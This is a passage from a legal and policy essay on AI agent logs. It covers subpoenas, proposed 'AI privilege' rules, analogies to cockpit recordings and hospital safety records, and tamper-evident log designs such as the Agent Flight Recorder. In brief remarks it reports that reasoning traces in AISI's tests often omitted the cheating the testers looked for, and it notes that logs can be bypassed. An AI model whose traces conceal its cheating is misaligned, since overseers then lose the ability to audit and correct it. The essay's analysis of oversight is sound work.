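A more ambitious argument comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook serves as Otto's memory and is therefore part of his mind. Many people now use AI assistants to remember things, rehearse arguments and try out ideas that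 they may drop a minute later. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, an AI assistant may be part of its user's mind, and reading its log would be close to reading the user's thoughts.

American courts don't give notebooks that status. In 1994 a federal judge enforced a Senate committee's subpoena for Senator Bob Packwood's private diaries. Thoughts aren't off limits in a civil case either. The tenant's lawyer can ask the landlord under oath what she intended, and she must answer truthfully unless the answer could incriminate her. But the lawyer can't copy the landlord's memory. If courts accepted the argument, she would still have to answer questions about what she told the agent, but she wouldn't have to hand over the record. That protection would be valuable, but it would require a new legal rule.

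The argument also fits some log entries better than others. Clark and Chalmers required that Otto always have the notebook at hand and trust its contents without checking. A private conversation in which the landlord tries out reasons for keeping the deposit might meet that test. The agent's reasoning trace for choosing the old repair quote probably doesn't, since the landlord may have been asleep and never had the thought. The claim the agent sent to the tenant is an act towards someone else, so privacy of thought can't justify keeping it secret.

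Agency law has an idea that sounds similar but has the opposite effect. DeMott describes a human agent as "an extension of the principal's legal personality", so the agent's authorised acts count as the principal's own, as does the agent's knowledge of facts that matter to the task. If courts extended the rule to software, they could treat the landlord as knowing the date on the repair quote because her agent had read it. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* treats making principals bear the consequences of acting through others as one of the central functions of agency law. Anyone who borrows the duty of loyalty from that law has to explain why the landlord should be owed loyalty without bearing those consequences.

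### The helper who testifies

Human agents sometimes testify against the people they work for. In October 2017, during a grand jury investigation of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, prosecutors subpoenaed the estate agent who had helped him buy a flat in Virginia. Inman's *Why Paul Manafort's real estate agent was forced to testify in court* (2017) reports that the agent's lawyers objected, citing laws in Virginia and the District of Columbia that require estate agents to keep clients' personal and financial information confidential. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2017) rejected the objection, and the agent had to testify. The court held that the information was not privileged and that the government needed no special justification to obtain it.

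Accountants are in much the same position. The US Supreme Court held in 1973 that a taxpayer could not use her right against self-incrimination to keep the tax authorities from getting records she had given to her accountant. Even lawyers, whose conversations with clients are usually privileged, must sometimes testify. Kahn reported for Lawfare that the same Washington court had ordered a former lawyer, apparently Manafort's, to give evidence to the grand jury, partly because privilege does not cover communications that further a crime. A duty of confidentiality stops a helper from gossiping or selling secrets, but it has never allowed a helper to defy a valid subpoena.

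Defenders of the loyalty view can accept all this and reply that courts could reasonably make human helpers testify because forgetting and expense limited what came out, and that a log weakens both limits. A human assistant forgets most of what she hears and remembers the rest in outline. In a small dispute, lawyers may never question her because it costs too much. Even in federal court, a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) is normally limited to one day of seven hours. A log preserves the landlord's exact words for as long as the provider stores them, and a lawyer can search years of it for the word "deposit" in seconds.

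The Supreme Court accepted a version of this reasoning in *Carpenter*, the case about phone location records. It said that phone companies, unlike a nosy neighbour, are always alert and have an almost infallible memory. But the Court still let police obtain the records if they got a warrant. The reply about forgetting likewise supports shorter retention and stricter conditions for access, but it doesn't show that a judge should never see a log. Email is also verbatim and searchable, and courts have admitted it for decades.

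Calling the log complete is also an exaggeration. In AISI's tests, reasoning traces often left out the conduct the testers were looking for. An assistant could tell the judge that the landlord was joking, or that she changed her mind on the phone an hour later, while the log might contain only the instruction. An exact record can also help establish the truth as well as hurt the user. Kolt cites legal scholars who welcome the records of self-driving cars because they improve on "fallible human memory". The verbatim storage that worries the landlord also gives the tenant a reason to trust the log.

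### Recording, volunteering and obeying

People who say an agent should not inform on its user may mean that it should not record what she does, that it should not volunteer what it knows, or that it should not obey a court. Loyalty supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

The case against volunteering information is the strongest. An agent that noticed the date on the old quote and sent the landlord's instruction to the tenant would be communicating confidential information for a third party's purposes, which section 8.05 forbids human agents to do. But the Restatement's official commentary lets an agent tell the police that the principal is committing or about to commit a crime, and statutes require some reports. The landlord's agent could also refuse to send a misleading claim without telling anyone else. Loyalty doesn't oblige a human agent to help with fraud, because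 section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions.

Loyalty only partly supports the claim about recording. It counts against records that the user doesn't need and that mainly serve the provider. But she needs some records to find out whether the agent was loyal. In Riedl and Desai's example, the buyer can discover the $425 offer only if the agent's search results are kept. So the user has her own reason to want tool calls logged, apart from what any regulator or court might want. She has less need for a stored copy of her own words, since she knows roughly what she asked for, but an outside overseer still needs that copy.

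Loyalty does not justify disobeying a court. Riedl and Desai make an exception for illegal acts, and human agents have no right to disobey a court either. If the landlord told her agent to delete everything because the tenant was about to sue, she would be violating her duty to preserve evidence, and a loyal human assistant would have to refuse. But loyalty can justify responding carefully to a demand for records. The estate agent's lawyers objected before he testified. A provider could similarly tell the landlord about a subpoena where the law allows, give her time to object, and hand over only what the subpoena covers.

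Kolt objects more broadly to building agents around one person. He thinks "single-minded loyalty" is too narrow a goal, because an agent devoted only to its user may harm other people and make misuse easier. The tenant is one of those people. He never chose the agent, yet a rule that protects only the landlord would harm him for the sake of her privacy.

### What the landlord's agent would keep

In the deposit case, a loyal agent would need all five log entries while it worked, but it would treat them differently once the claim had been sent.

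| Entry | What a loyal agent would do with it | Effect on the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | Delete it soon, unless the landlord wants to keep it | He loses his best evidence of bad faith |
| 2. Email search | Keep it long enough for her to check the result | Small, since the quote is still in her mailbox |
| 3. Reasoning trace | Let her inspect it, then delete it | He loses a possible link between the instruction and the quote |
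| 4. Approval | Keep it, because it shows what she allowed | None |
| 5. Message sent | Leave the copy in her sent folder | None, since he received it |

The first row is the difficult one. A human assistant given the same order might have remembered it when the tenant's lawyer asked. If the agent deletes the instruction at once, the only remaining witness is the landlord, who has a reason to remember it in a self-serving way. That leaves the tenant worse off than if a human assistant had handled the order. If the provider keeps the instruction for five years, the tenant has better evidence than a human assistant could have given, because no assistant would remember the exact words for that long.

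Someone who takes the comparison with human helpers seriously should therefore accept a short retention period instead of immediate deletion. If the agent kept its log for thirty days, the instruction would still exist if the tenant received the claim and threatened to sue within the week. The landlord would then have to export the log or switch off the deletion, even if she had told the agent to forget the instruction.

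## The case for keeping logs but restricting their use in court

If the landlord's log is deleted after thirty days, it will be gone before anyone can discover, perhaps a year later, that the same agent misread dates in thousands of mailboxes. One compromise is to keep the log for people who investigate such failures, but change the law so that others can't use it against the landlord.

The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In a June 2025 post on X, he called for something like an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be "like talking to a lawyer or a doctor" (Roth and Wexler, *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*). He repeated the comparison that September in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025), noting that people tell AI increasingly personal things. OpenAI had its own reasons to want such a rule,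 because a court had ordered it in May to preserve users' chats for a copyright lawsuit.

Altman was talking about conversations, but an agent's log also records the agent's actions. A law could protect either one without the other. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* lists records of agents' actions, stored memories, and chats that mix several purposes among the matters any such law would have to settle.

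### Privilege, use bars and immunity

The law can protect the landlord in three ways:

- **Privilege.** Unless she consents or an exception applies, she may keep her instruction from the tenant, a prosecutor and a safety regulator alike.
- **A bar on one use.** The law forbids a particular use, such as the tenant's lawsuit, and allows the rest, such as a safety investigation.
- **Immunity.** Others may read the log, but the landlord escapes some consequence of what it reveals, such as the penalty for bad faith.

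Altman asked for a privilege, the least selective of these restrictions. It would keep the log from overseers as well as the user's opponents in court, unless the legislature wrote an exception for overseers. The police might still be able to seize the log. Roth and Wexler point out that privilege doesn't block a valid search warrant, although a judge can limit what investigators may read afterwards.

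### Robbins's reply

Robbins's November 2025 essay *Against an AI Privilege* starts from the principle that courts are entitled to everyone's evidence. American courts make exceptions reluctantly, and Robbins finds four elements in those they recognise: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the listener, communication for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence.

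Lawyers and therapists can lose their licences for betraying a confidence, but an AI system has no licence to lose, and its provider can rewrite its terms of service. Robbins thinks it is irrelevant that a chatbot may do some of what a therapist does, because the law protects relationships rather than functions. Calculators do some of the same work as accountants, but nobody proposes a privilege for them on that basis. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York adopted the point about human relationships when he refused to protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude in *United States v. Heppner*.

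Roth and Wexler, both law professors, think this reasoning overlooks part of the existing law. Attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with people who aren't lawyers, if the client needs them to get legal help. In the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court saw no significant difference between a lawyer who sends a client to an interpreter and a client who brings one along. On this view, the privilege could also cover a person's conversation with a chatbot that she uses to organise her facts before seeing her lawyer. She would have to prove that the conversation was necessary, or close to it, and the usual exception for crime or fraud would apply.

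Both sides tie the protection to a human lawyer, but they disagree about how much of the software around that lawyer it should cover. Neither argument would protect the landlord's request to "find grounds to keep the deposit", because she wasn't preparing to consult a lawyer. Roth and Wexler's test might protect her later, if the tenant threatened to sue and she asked the agent to arrange the emails for her lawyer.

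Roth and Wexler add that any federal trial judge could create a new AI privilege, since federal law leaves privileges to the courts' "reason and experience". The judge would need a way to decide which conversations deserve it.

### Wigmore's four conditions

The classic test comes from John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904. He would grant a privilege only under four conditions:

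1. The person communicated in confidence that the communication would stay private.
2. Confidentiality is essential to the relationship between the parties.
3. The community thinks the relationship ought to be carefully fostered.
4. Disclosure would injure the relationship more than it would help to decide the case correctly.

The landlord may well have typed her instruction in confidence. The judge in *Heppner* thought that a user could not reasonably expect confidentiality, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to third parties. The New York City Bar Association's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege* urges caution about relying on such policies to rule out confidentiality. Email and cloud storage companies publish similar terms, yet lawyers may keep clients' files with them if they take reasonable precautions. The Association concedes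 that the comparison is imperfect, since AI systems engage with the substance of what people write. The agent's message to the tenant was plainly not sent in confidence, because he was meant to read it.

It is harder to argue that confidentiality is essential. Robbins finds no evidence that a privilege would produce a comparable public benefit, and notes that people already confide in services without one. They may do so only because they don't know the law. But this condition is about human candour and has little to do with an agent's tool calls, because the agent will search the mailbox whether or not a court can later see the search.

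The third condition depends on what the user wants from the agent. Roth and Wexler describe public defenders in San Francisco so overloaded that they risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases. A community might well want to foster AI advice for people who can't get a lawyer. It has less reason to foster the use of AI for the landlord's errand. No privilege would have covered the same job if she had given it to a property manager or an estate agent.

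Her instruction is weakest on the last condition because it is the tenant's best evidence of bad faith. If the same log holds a conversation about her health, the balance favors protecting that conversation, because disclosing it would hurt her and give the court no information about the deposit. Wigmore's test would therefore probably protect some conversations with an agent, but not this instruction or the agent's actions.

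American courts treat the conditions as guidance, while Canadian judges apply them case by case and can grant partial protection. In *M. (A.) v. Ryan* (1997), a woman sued a psychiatrist for sexual assault, and he asked for another psychiatrist's notes of her treatment. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that let his lawyers and experts, but not him, see some of the notes. A judge could handle an agent's log the same way.

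### Aircraft and hospitals

American law already restricts how several kinds of safety records can be used in court. These rules are better models for agent logs than therapist-patient privilege, because lawmakers wrote them for records that overseers need.

| Record | Who is protected | What the rule blocks | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit voice and video recordings | In practice, the crew | Discovery by a party to a court case | A judge finds that a fair trial requires release |
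| Safety reports to NASA | People who report, and others named in the reports | Enforcement action by the aviation regulator | Accidents and criminal offences |
| Routine flight data from approved programmes | The airline and its employees | Enforcement action by the aviation regulator | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| Patient safety work product | Hospitals, doctors and others who report | Subpoenas, discovery and use as evidence, including in disciplinary proceedings | Certain criminal cases, after private review by a judge |

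Cockpit recordings are the closest match to a log that captures people's own words. Section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code generally bars parties to a lawsuit from using discovery to obtain a cockpit recording. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* section also bars the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from releasing the recording to the public, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant.

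If a party says the published parts aren't enough, the judge reviews the material in private. She may order the release of more of the transcript if the party needs it for a fair trial. She may release the recording itself only if the transcript still leaves the party without enough information. She must then limit its use to that case and forbid sharing it with anyone who doesn't need it for the case. If the recording becomes evidence, it stays under seal.

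Section 1154 also keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Board's regulations apply this bar to its conclusions about the cause of a crash but not to its investigators' factual findings, so crash victims can still prove what happened.

The NASA programme, which began in 1975, combines a limit on how reports can be used with an immunity for the people who file them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and removes names before sharing its findings. Section 91.25, the *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids the Federal Aviation Administration to use these reports, or information derived from them, in enforcement. The ban does not cover information about accidents and crimes.

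That rule doesn't stop the FAA from learning of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller. The immunity deals with this gap. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) circular, the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
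- The FAA had not found him in violation during the previous five years.
- He sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned of it.

The exclusion of accidents matters for the comparison with AI because the programme encourages people to report near misses, whereas most disputes about agents will reach a court only after somebody has lost something. The rule also binds only the FAA, so it does not protect a pilot from a passenger's lawsuit.

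Restricting the use of records can encourage companies to share them, even when machines produce them automatically. Aircraft sensors record automatically, but airlines were free to decide whether to collect the data and analyse it in a safety programme. In its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) rule, the FAA promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This promise encouraged companies to share the data. Providers of AI agents face a similar choice about sharing logs with outside investigators, so the example partly answers the objection that nobody needs to reward users for being frank when agents keep logs automatically.

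Hospitals receive the broadest protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 aimed to encourage people to report and analyse medical errors. The U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* shield "patient safety work product" from subpoenas and discovery in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings. Under an exception in the Code's *Patient Safety Improvement* provisions, a criminal court can obtain it if a judge reviews it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case, and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Civil litigants still can't use it, because under the *Continued protection of patient safety work product* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, material disclosed for a criminal case loses its confidentiality but keeps its privilege.

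However, the Act does not treat a patient's medical record, or any other original patient or hospital record, as work product. An injured patient can therefore obtain the chart that shows which drug the nurse gave, but not the hospital's later analysis of why the nurse gave it. An agent's activity log resembles the chart, while a provider's report on why its agent misread the repair quote resembles the analysis. The hospital rule therefore supports protecting the provider's report but is a poor precedent for protecting the log.

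European law makes a similar compromise for cockpit recordings. A 2010 EU regulation reserves them for safety investigations, but the responsible national authority can release them for another purpose if the benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation and future ones. Robbins notes that the GDPR protects personal data but creates no evidentiary privilege for conversations with AI.

### Messages and actions

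For most messages to an agent, restricting their use in court works better than making them privileged. Overseers could still read the user's instructions, and a judge would decide whether the user's opponent in court needs them too. Privilege makes sense for a smaller group of messages, where someone seeks help with matters the law already protects people in discussing frankly, such as preparing to see a lawyer.

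If a legislature copied the cockpit rule, the judge in the deposit case would first ask what the tenant could prove without the log. The tenant has the message and can obtain the repair quote from the landlord's mailbox. These show that the claim was false, but not whether the landlord meant it to be. The judge would probably release the instruction to the tenant under seal. The tenant would then learn the landlord's secret, but her other tenants and her business partner would not. The rest of her log would stay closed unless the tenant showed a need for it. These limits would apply even if she had no lawyer to ask for them.

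This procedure would take up a lot of judges' time if courts used it often. Plane crashes are rare, and the sums at stake can justify hours of private review. A deposit dispute can't justify much, and there could be millions of them. A quicker version might let the judge read only the entries that mention the flat, or presume that an instruction is available when it led directly to the disputed act.

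An agent's actions need less protection from opponents in court than its communications with the user. Privileges generally protect communications, while tool calls, payments and sent messages are conduct, often towards someone else. Roth and Wexler make the same distinction for lawyers, whose privilege does not cover conduct they merely witness. A log of actions can still reveal private matters, such as a search for a clinic, so judges would need to redact it. But there is little reason to hide the payment or deletion that caused the harm.

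Immunity is better suited to accidental actions, which aviation law also treats differently from deliberate ones. Suppose the landlord asked for a fair calculation and then discovered that the agent had misread the date. If she reported the mistake within ten days and withdrew the claim, a housing regulator could reasonably waive a fine, because her report would reveal a fault that may affect other users. The regulator should not excuse her from returning the deposit, because the tenant lost money whether or not the landlord meant any harm.

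### Two bills

Legislators have so far been more interested in simple rules. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) had one operative sentence, which would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional". The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists the existing privileges for lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals.

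The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and lawyer, argued that people get the best advice only when they can lay out all the facts, including what they did wrong. He wanted the courts to work out the details, as Sievers (2026) reported in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*. The House passed the bill by 53 votes to 4 in February, but the Senate Judiciary Committee held it on 11 March without a vote. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracker, lists it as dead from 14 June.

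Those details would have been difficult. A client who asks a lawyer to find grounds for keeping a deposit is normally seeking legal advice, so the landlord could have claimed the new privilege for her instruction. The tenant would have replied that the landlord had ordered an errand or wanted help with a fraud. The bill did not specify how to separate advice from errands, whether the provider could read a privileged conversation, or how to treat the agent's actions. Robbins predicted that sorting conversations by purpose would be unworkable at the scale people use AI. That seems too pessimistic for the few logs that reach a judge, but it is a fair criticism of a law that gives no guidance on how to sort them.

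Representative Valerie Foushee introduced the *People-First Chatbot Act* (H.R. 9619) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 9 July 2026. It would stop any "Government entity" from compelling a provider to hand over chat logs without a warrant under the federal wiretap law. Such a warrant is harder to get than an ordinary one because the judge must find probable cause of a listed crime and must also find that normal methods of investigation have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. The bill would also limit retention to five years unless the law required longer, let users delete their logs, and bar providers from telling users that their logs were confidential. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

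This bill would help the landlord against a prosecutor who goes to the provider, but not against the tenant, who can ask her for the log directly. Rep. Foushee's office (2026) describes the provision as a limit on law enforcement, but the operative text covers government entities in general. A regulator investigating why an agent had misread thousands of dates would rarely be investigating a crime on the wiretap list. Unless the bill exempted regulators, it could obstruct their safety work by denying them the logs while the tenant kept his access, the reverse of what supporters of restricted use want. A better draft would let safety regulators see the logs but forbid them to pass users' words to prosecutors without a warrant.

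### Lost proof

Restricting the use of logs makes it harder for some victims to prove their cases. Supporters reply that a privilege protects a communication but not the facts behind it. The tenant's lawyer could still ask the landlord when she had the floor repaired, and the old quote would remain an ordinary document. Robbins worries that people would "launder" sensitive files by passing them through an AI system, but in American law an existing document does not become privileged because a client gives a copy to her lawyer, and a sensible rule for AI would include the same limit.

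Courts also don't let people use a privilege selectively. If the landlord blamed the agent and produced its search results to prove the error, a judge could order her to produce the instruction that started the search.

These replies are good enough for disputes about what an agent did, but weaker where liability depends on what the user intended, as it does in the tenant's claim to a penalty. The fair-trial exception for cockpit recordings addresses this problem, and any restriction on agent logs would need a similar exception.

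### A shield for the provider

Robbins's other main objection is that a privilege would mostly protect AI companies. Regulators need records of how models behave, and a company could promise its customers secrecy while hiding evidence of its own failures.

The usual reply, that the privilege would belong to the user as it belongs to a client and not the lawyer, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the tenant sues the provider for letting its agent send false claims. The log that proves his case also contains the landlord's instruction. If she held a privilege over the log, she could refuse to release it, which would benefit the provider. If a rule instead barred only the use of the log against her, the tenant could still use it against the provider. The judge could remove her name and seal the entry.

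The hospital rule protects the institution that may have caused the harm, so copying it without its limits would be worse. Patients and hospitals have repeatedly gone to court over whether a document is an original record or protected analysis. AI providers would have the same incentive to label ordinary logs as safety work, so a statute would have to say that activity logs never qualify.

Robbins would regulate providers' handling of data instead of creating a privilege. He recommends short default retention periods, consent before companies train models on sensitive conversations, independent audits, and specific confidentiality laws for uses such as crisis support. In court, he would rely on redaction, protective orders and private review by the judge. The cockpit rule is similar, but it makes those safeguards compulsory and puts the burden on the party who wants the record.

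The International Center for Law & Economics also argues that it is hard to justify keeping conversations from a court, as Altman proposes, while the provider remains free to read them for training or advertising. A lawyer who sold clients' secrets to advertisers would likewise have a weak case for withholding them from a judge. The Center suggests that a credible privilege might cover only conversations that the provider is legally forbidden, or technically unable, to read.

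## The case for logs that only the user can open

A provider that holds no readable copy of a conversation can't train on it, use it for advertising or hand it to a court. Encryption can make agent logs unreadable to the provider, and related techniques let outsiders check that nobody has altered a log, even if they can't read it. Combining the two gives a record that anyone can verify but only the user can open. Unlike zero retention, under which the provider stores nothing, this approach preserves the evidence in case the user needs it or a judge orders her to produce it.

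### Hashes, chains and trees

A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns any digital content into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole mailbox. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the text.

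Nobody knows how to calculate the text from its hash either, but someone may be able to guess a short text. If the tenant had the hash of the landlord's instruction, he could hash "find grounds to keep the deposit" and thousands of similar sentences until one matched. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing it prevents this.

Hashes can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. In the deposit case, the email search would contain the hash of the landlord's instruction, the reasoning trace would contain the hash of the email search, and so on. If the landlord later changed her instruction to "work out a fair deduction", its hash would no longer match the one stored with the email search. She could replace the stored hash, but that would change the email search entry, so she would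 also have to update the hash in every later entry. A computer can do this in moments, so the chain exposes the change only if someone else already holds a later hash from the original log.

Checking one entry in a long chain can mean recalculating thousands of others. A Merkle tree makes the check much quicker. For a batch of 100 events, the software hashes each event, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 50 hashes. It repeats the pairing, duplicating the last hash when the number is odd, to get 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. This final hash, called the root, is seven levels above the event hashes and depends on all of them.

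To prove that her instruction belongs to the batch, the landlord gives the tenant the instruction and the seven hashes he needs to compute the root from it. He combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root. The hashes are 32 bytes each, or 224 bytes in total, and he doesn't see the other 99 events. Proofs grow slowly as logs get longer. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448 bytes, or fourteen hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

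### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a prototype that applies these techniques to agents. The prototype intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields. For the message to the tenant, those fields might contain the following.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs that the model proposed | "Send email", with the tenant's address and the claim |
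| Policy evaluation | The automatic rules that checked the proposal, and their verdicts | A rule that allows email to existing contacts |
| Human approval | Whether a person agreed, who and when, and the request that person saw | No separate approval, because of the landlord's setting |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The request to her email host |
| Effects | The result or error | The host's confirmation |
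| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources the agent retrieved, and earlier outputs it used | The hash of the old repair quote |
| Code provenance | The versions of the agent and its tools | The version running that night |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that requested the action, and the authority it passed on | None |

"Intent" here means the action the model proposed, not the landlord's purpose. None of the eight fields is reserved for the user's instruction, so a log built to this design might not contain the sentence the tenant most wants.

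The design also excludes reasoning traces. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that traces vary between models and versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging them. Overseers may lose less than they expect, because the traces in AISI's tests often left out the cheating. The context field would still show that the agent had retrieved the old quote before it wrote the claim, but not why the agent relied on it.

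The recorder can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key. It derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives each event's key from the batch key. Someone who receives the key to one event can't use it to work out the other keys. The time, tool name and hashes stay readable so outsiders can check the log.

At the end of each epoch, the recorder publishes a 32-byte value on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. To compute the value, the recorder joins the root of the new batch, M<sub>t</sub>, to the value it published for the previous batch, R<sub>t−1</sub>, and hashes the result: R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>). If someone deletes a whole batch, recomputing the next value gives a result that doesn't match the published one. Only events since the last publication can be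 rewritten undetected. An agent that produces one event a second and publishes every 100 events leaves a gap of about 100 seconds.

All this adds very little overhead. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

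They also attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. They edited, deleted and reordered events, and they forked the log, keeping two versions to show to different people. The full system detected every attack and raised no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final event, because no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected those changes, but only the published values exposed the forks, because each version was consistent with itself.

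Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the recorder mostly on synthetic workloads. Their real data consisted of 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, which they used to check the recorder's speed. The use of synthetic data matters little for the tampering results, which depend more on the mathematics of hashing than on what the agent was doing, but it matters more for their finding that structured fields help investigators. In a test where they planted the failure and wrote the searches themselves, a plain text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct event.

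A bigger weakness is that the recorder doesn't guarantee a complete log, which Bindschaedler and colleagues call an explicit non-goal. It protects only the events that reach it. If a provider sends an embarrassing tool call by another route, the log will omit the call and still pass every check. An attacker who controls the machine can also write false entries from then on. A verified log therefore proves that nobody changed the events after they were recorded, but not that the log is complete or accurate.

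### The IETF draft

Companies would need a common format before an outsider could check logs from many agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The proposal is a working draft by one person and expires in February 2027.

The draft links its records in a hash chain but does not use a Merkle tree. The Agent Flight Recorder keeps the contents in encrypted form, whereas the draft bans raw inputs and outputs, tool inputs and reasoning traces from the audit trail and stores only their hashes. A provider that wants to keep the originals must store them separately. If it discards them, the tenant would get only a hash of the landlord's instruction by subpoenaing the audit trail. He could use the hash to verify a copy of the instruction if he obtained one from her, but an investigator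 couldn't work out from the hash alone what she had asked for.

Sharif pays more attention to missing records. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a log entry before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. Sharif also prefers logs written by a separate component, because an agent that records itself could leave things out. These measures make omissions harder, although a provider that controls both the agent and the component could still evade them.

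Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one, so the draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's place and original hash but not its content. It also recommends keeping a hash of the full content if the record had one. The landlord could have her instruction erased, but someone with an exact copy of the record could still prove that it had existed. By default, the draft recommends keeping records for at least six months, or twelve for high-risk systems, which is far longer than the thirty days a loyal agent might need.

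*Mandato* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions against digitally signed permissions, falls somewhere between these designs. It replaces sensitive values in the log with hash commitments, which let the user reveal a value later and prove that it is the original. The log doesn't need to hold the personal data, but someone still has to keep a copy so that the user can reveal it.

### Who holds the keys

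In the Agent Flight Recorder, the company that operates the agent holds the keys and gives an auditor only those for the events under investigation. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this works in "cooperative audit, not under compelled full disclosure". If the tenant subpoenaed an epoch key, he could open every event in that batch, so a search for one instruction might expose 99 other events. With the master secret, he could open the whole log. A careful judge could order the release of only single event keys, but the encryption doesn't prevent a broader order.

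Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that future versions use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show a regulator that the agent had permission to send a message. It would be less useful to the tenant, who needs the landlord's actual words.

A more direct solution is to give the user the master secret. The landlord's phone could generate it, and the provider would store events it couldn't open. A subpoena or warrant served on the provider could still yield the readable metadata, which might show that the agent searched her email at 11.40 p.m. and sent a message twelve minutes later. That reveals much less than the instruction would, though a list of tool names and times can reveal a good deal about a person's life.

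But an agent that runs in the cloud has to read an instruction before it can act on it. Encrypting the log afterwards doesn't stop the provider from making another copy during the task, or a government from ordering it to make one. Governments can also put pressure on the encryption itself. *UK Tribunal Confirms Secret Apple Encryption Order* (Jungco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a British tribunal confirmed a secret order to Apple concerning encryption. A company that promises that only the user can open her log is describing how its system works now, and it may have to change that system without telling her.

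If the model runs on the user's own device and the log is kept there too, the provider has no copy. Google made a similar change to Location History, the feature at issue in *Chatrie*. It announced in December 2023 that it would store the data on users' phones by default and encrypt cloud backups so that it couldn't read them. According to *Supreme Court Restricts Geofence Warrants* (Brome, 2026), the change meant that Google could no longer tell police who had been in a given area at a given time. Police can still seize a phone, but they first need to know whose phone to look for.

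Zhang proposes a log of this kind for agents that run on personal computers. A small trusted program records every action and can hold risky ones until the user approves them. Zhang argues that people have a right to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their hardware. The landlord could use such a record to check her agent's loyalty.

The same log is weaker evidence for anyone else. Zhang's system protects it against the agent but not against a user who, like the landlord, has full administrative control of the computer. She could stop the program, change the stored events and rebuild the tree. If her software regularly sent the root to an outside service, she couldn't rewrite old entries without detection, although she could still delete them or refuse to show them. *Mandato* points out that EU law presumes the integrity of data with a "qualified" electronic timestamp from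 an approved company. With such timestamps, a log kept on her own laptop might persuade even a European judge who didn't trust her.

Sealed hardware could solve part of the remaining problem. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement of which software it is running, called remote attestation. A provider that ran the model there could process the landlord's instruction without its staff being able to read it. If the recorder ran there too, outsiders could check that the approved software was handling tool calls, which would make the log much harder to bypass. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that attackers might still steal the signing key or extract information through hardware flaws. Both they and Zhang leave the use of sealed hardware to future work.

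### Forced decryption in criminal cases

If only the landlord can open her log, a prosecutor may try to force her to open it. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody may be compelled in a criminal case to be a witness against himself. The Congressional Research Service's *Catch Me If You Scan* (2020) explains that this privilege doesn't protect the contents of documents she created voluntarily. Under the act-of-production doctrine, however, handing them over can itself count as testimony, because it admits that the documents exist, that she has them and that they are genuine.

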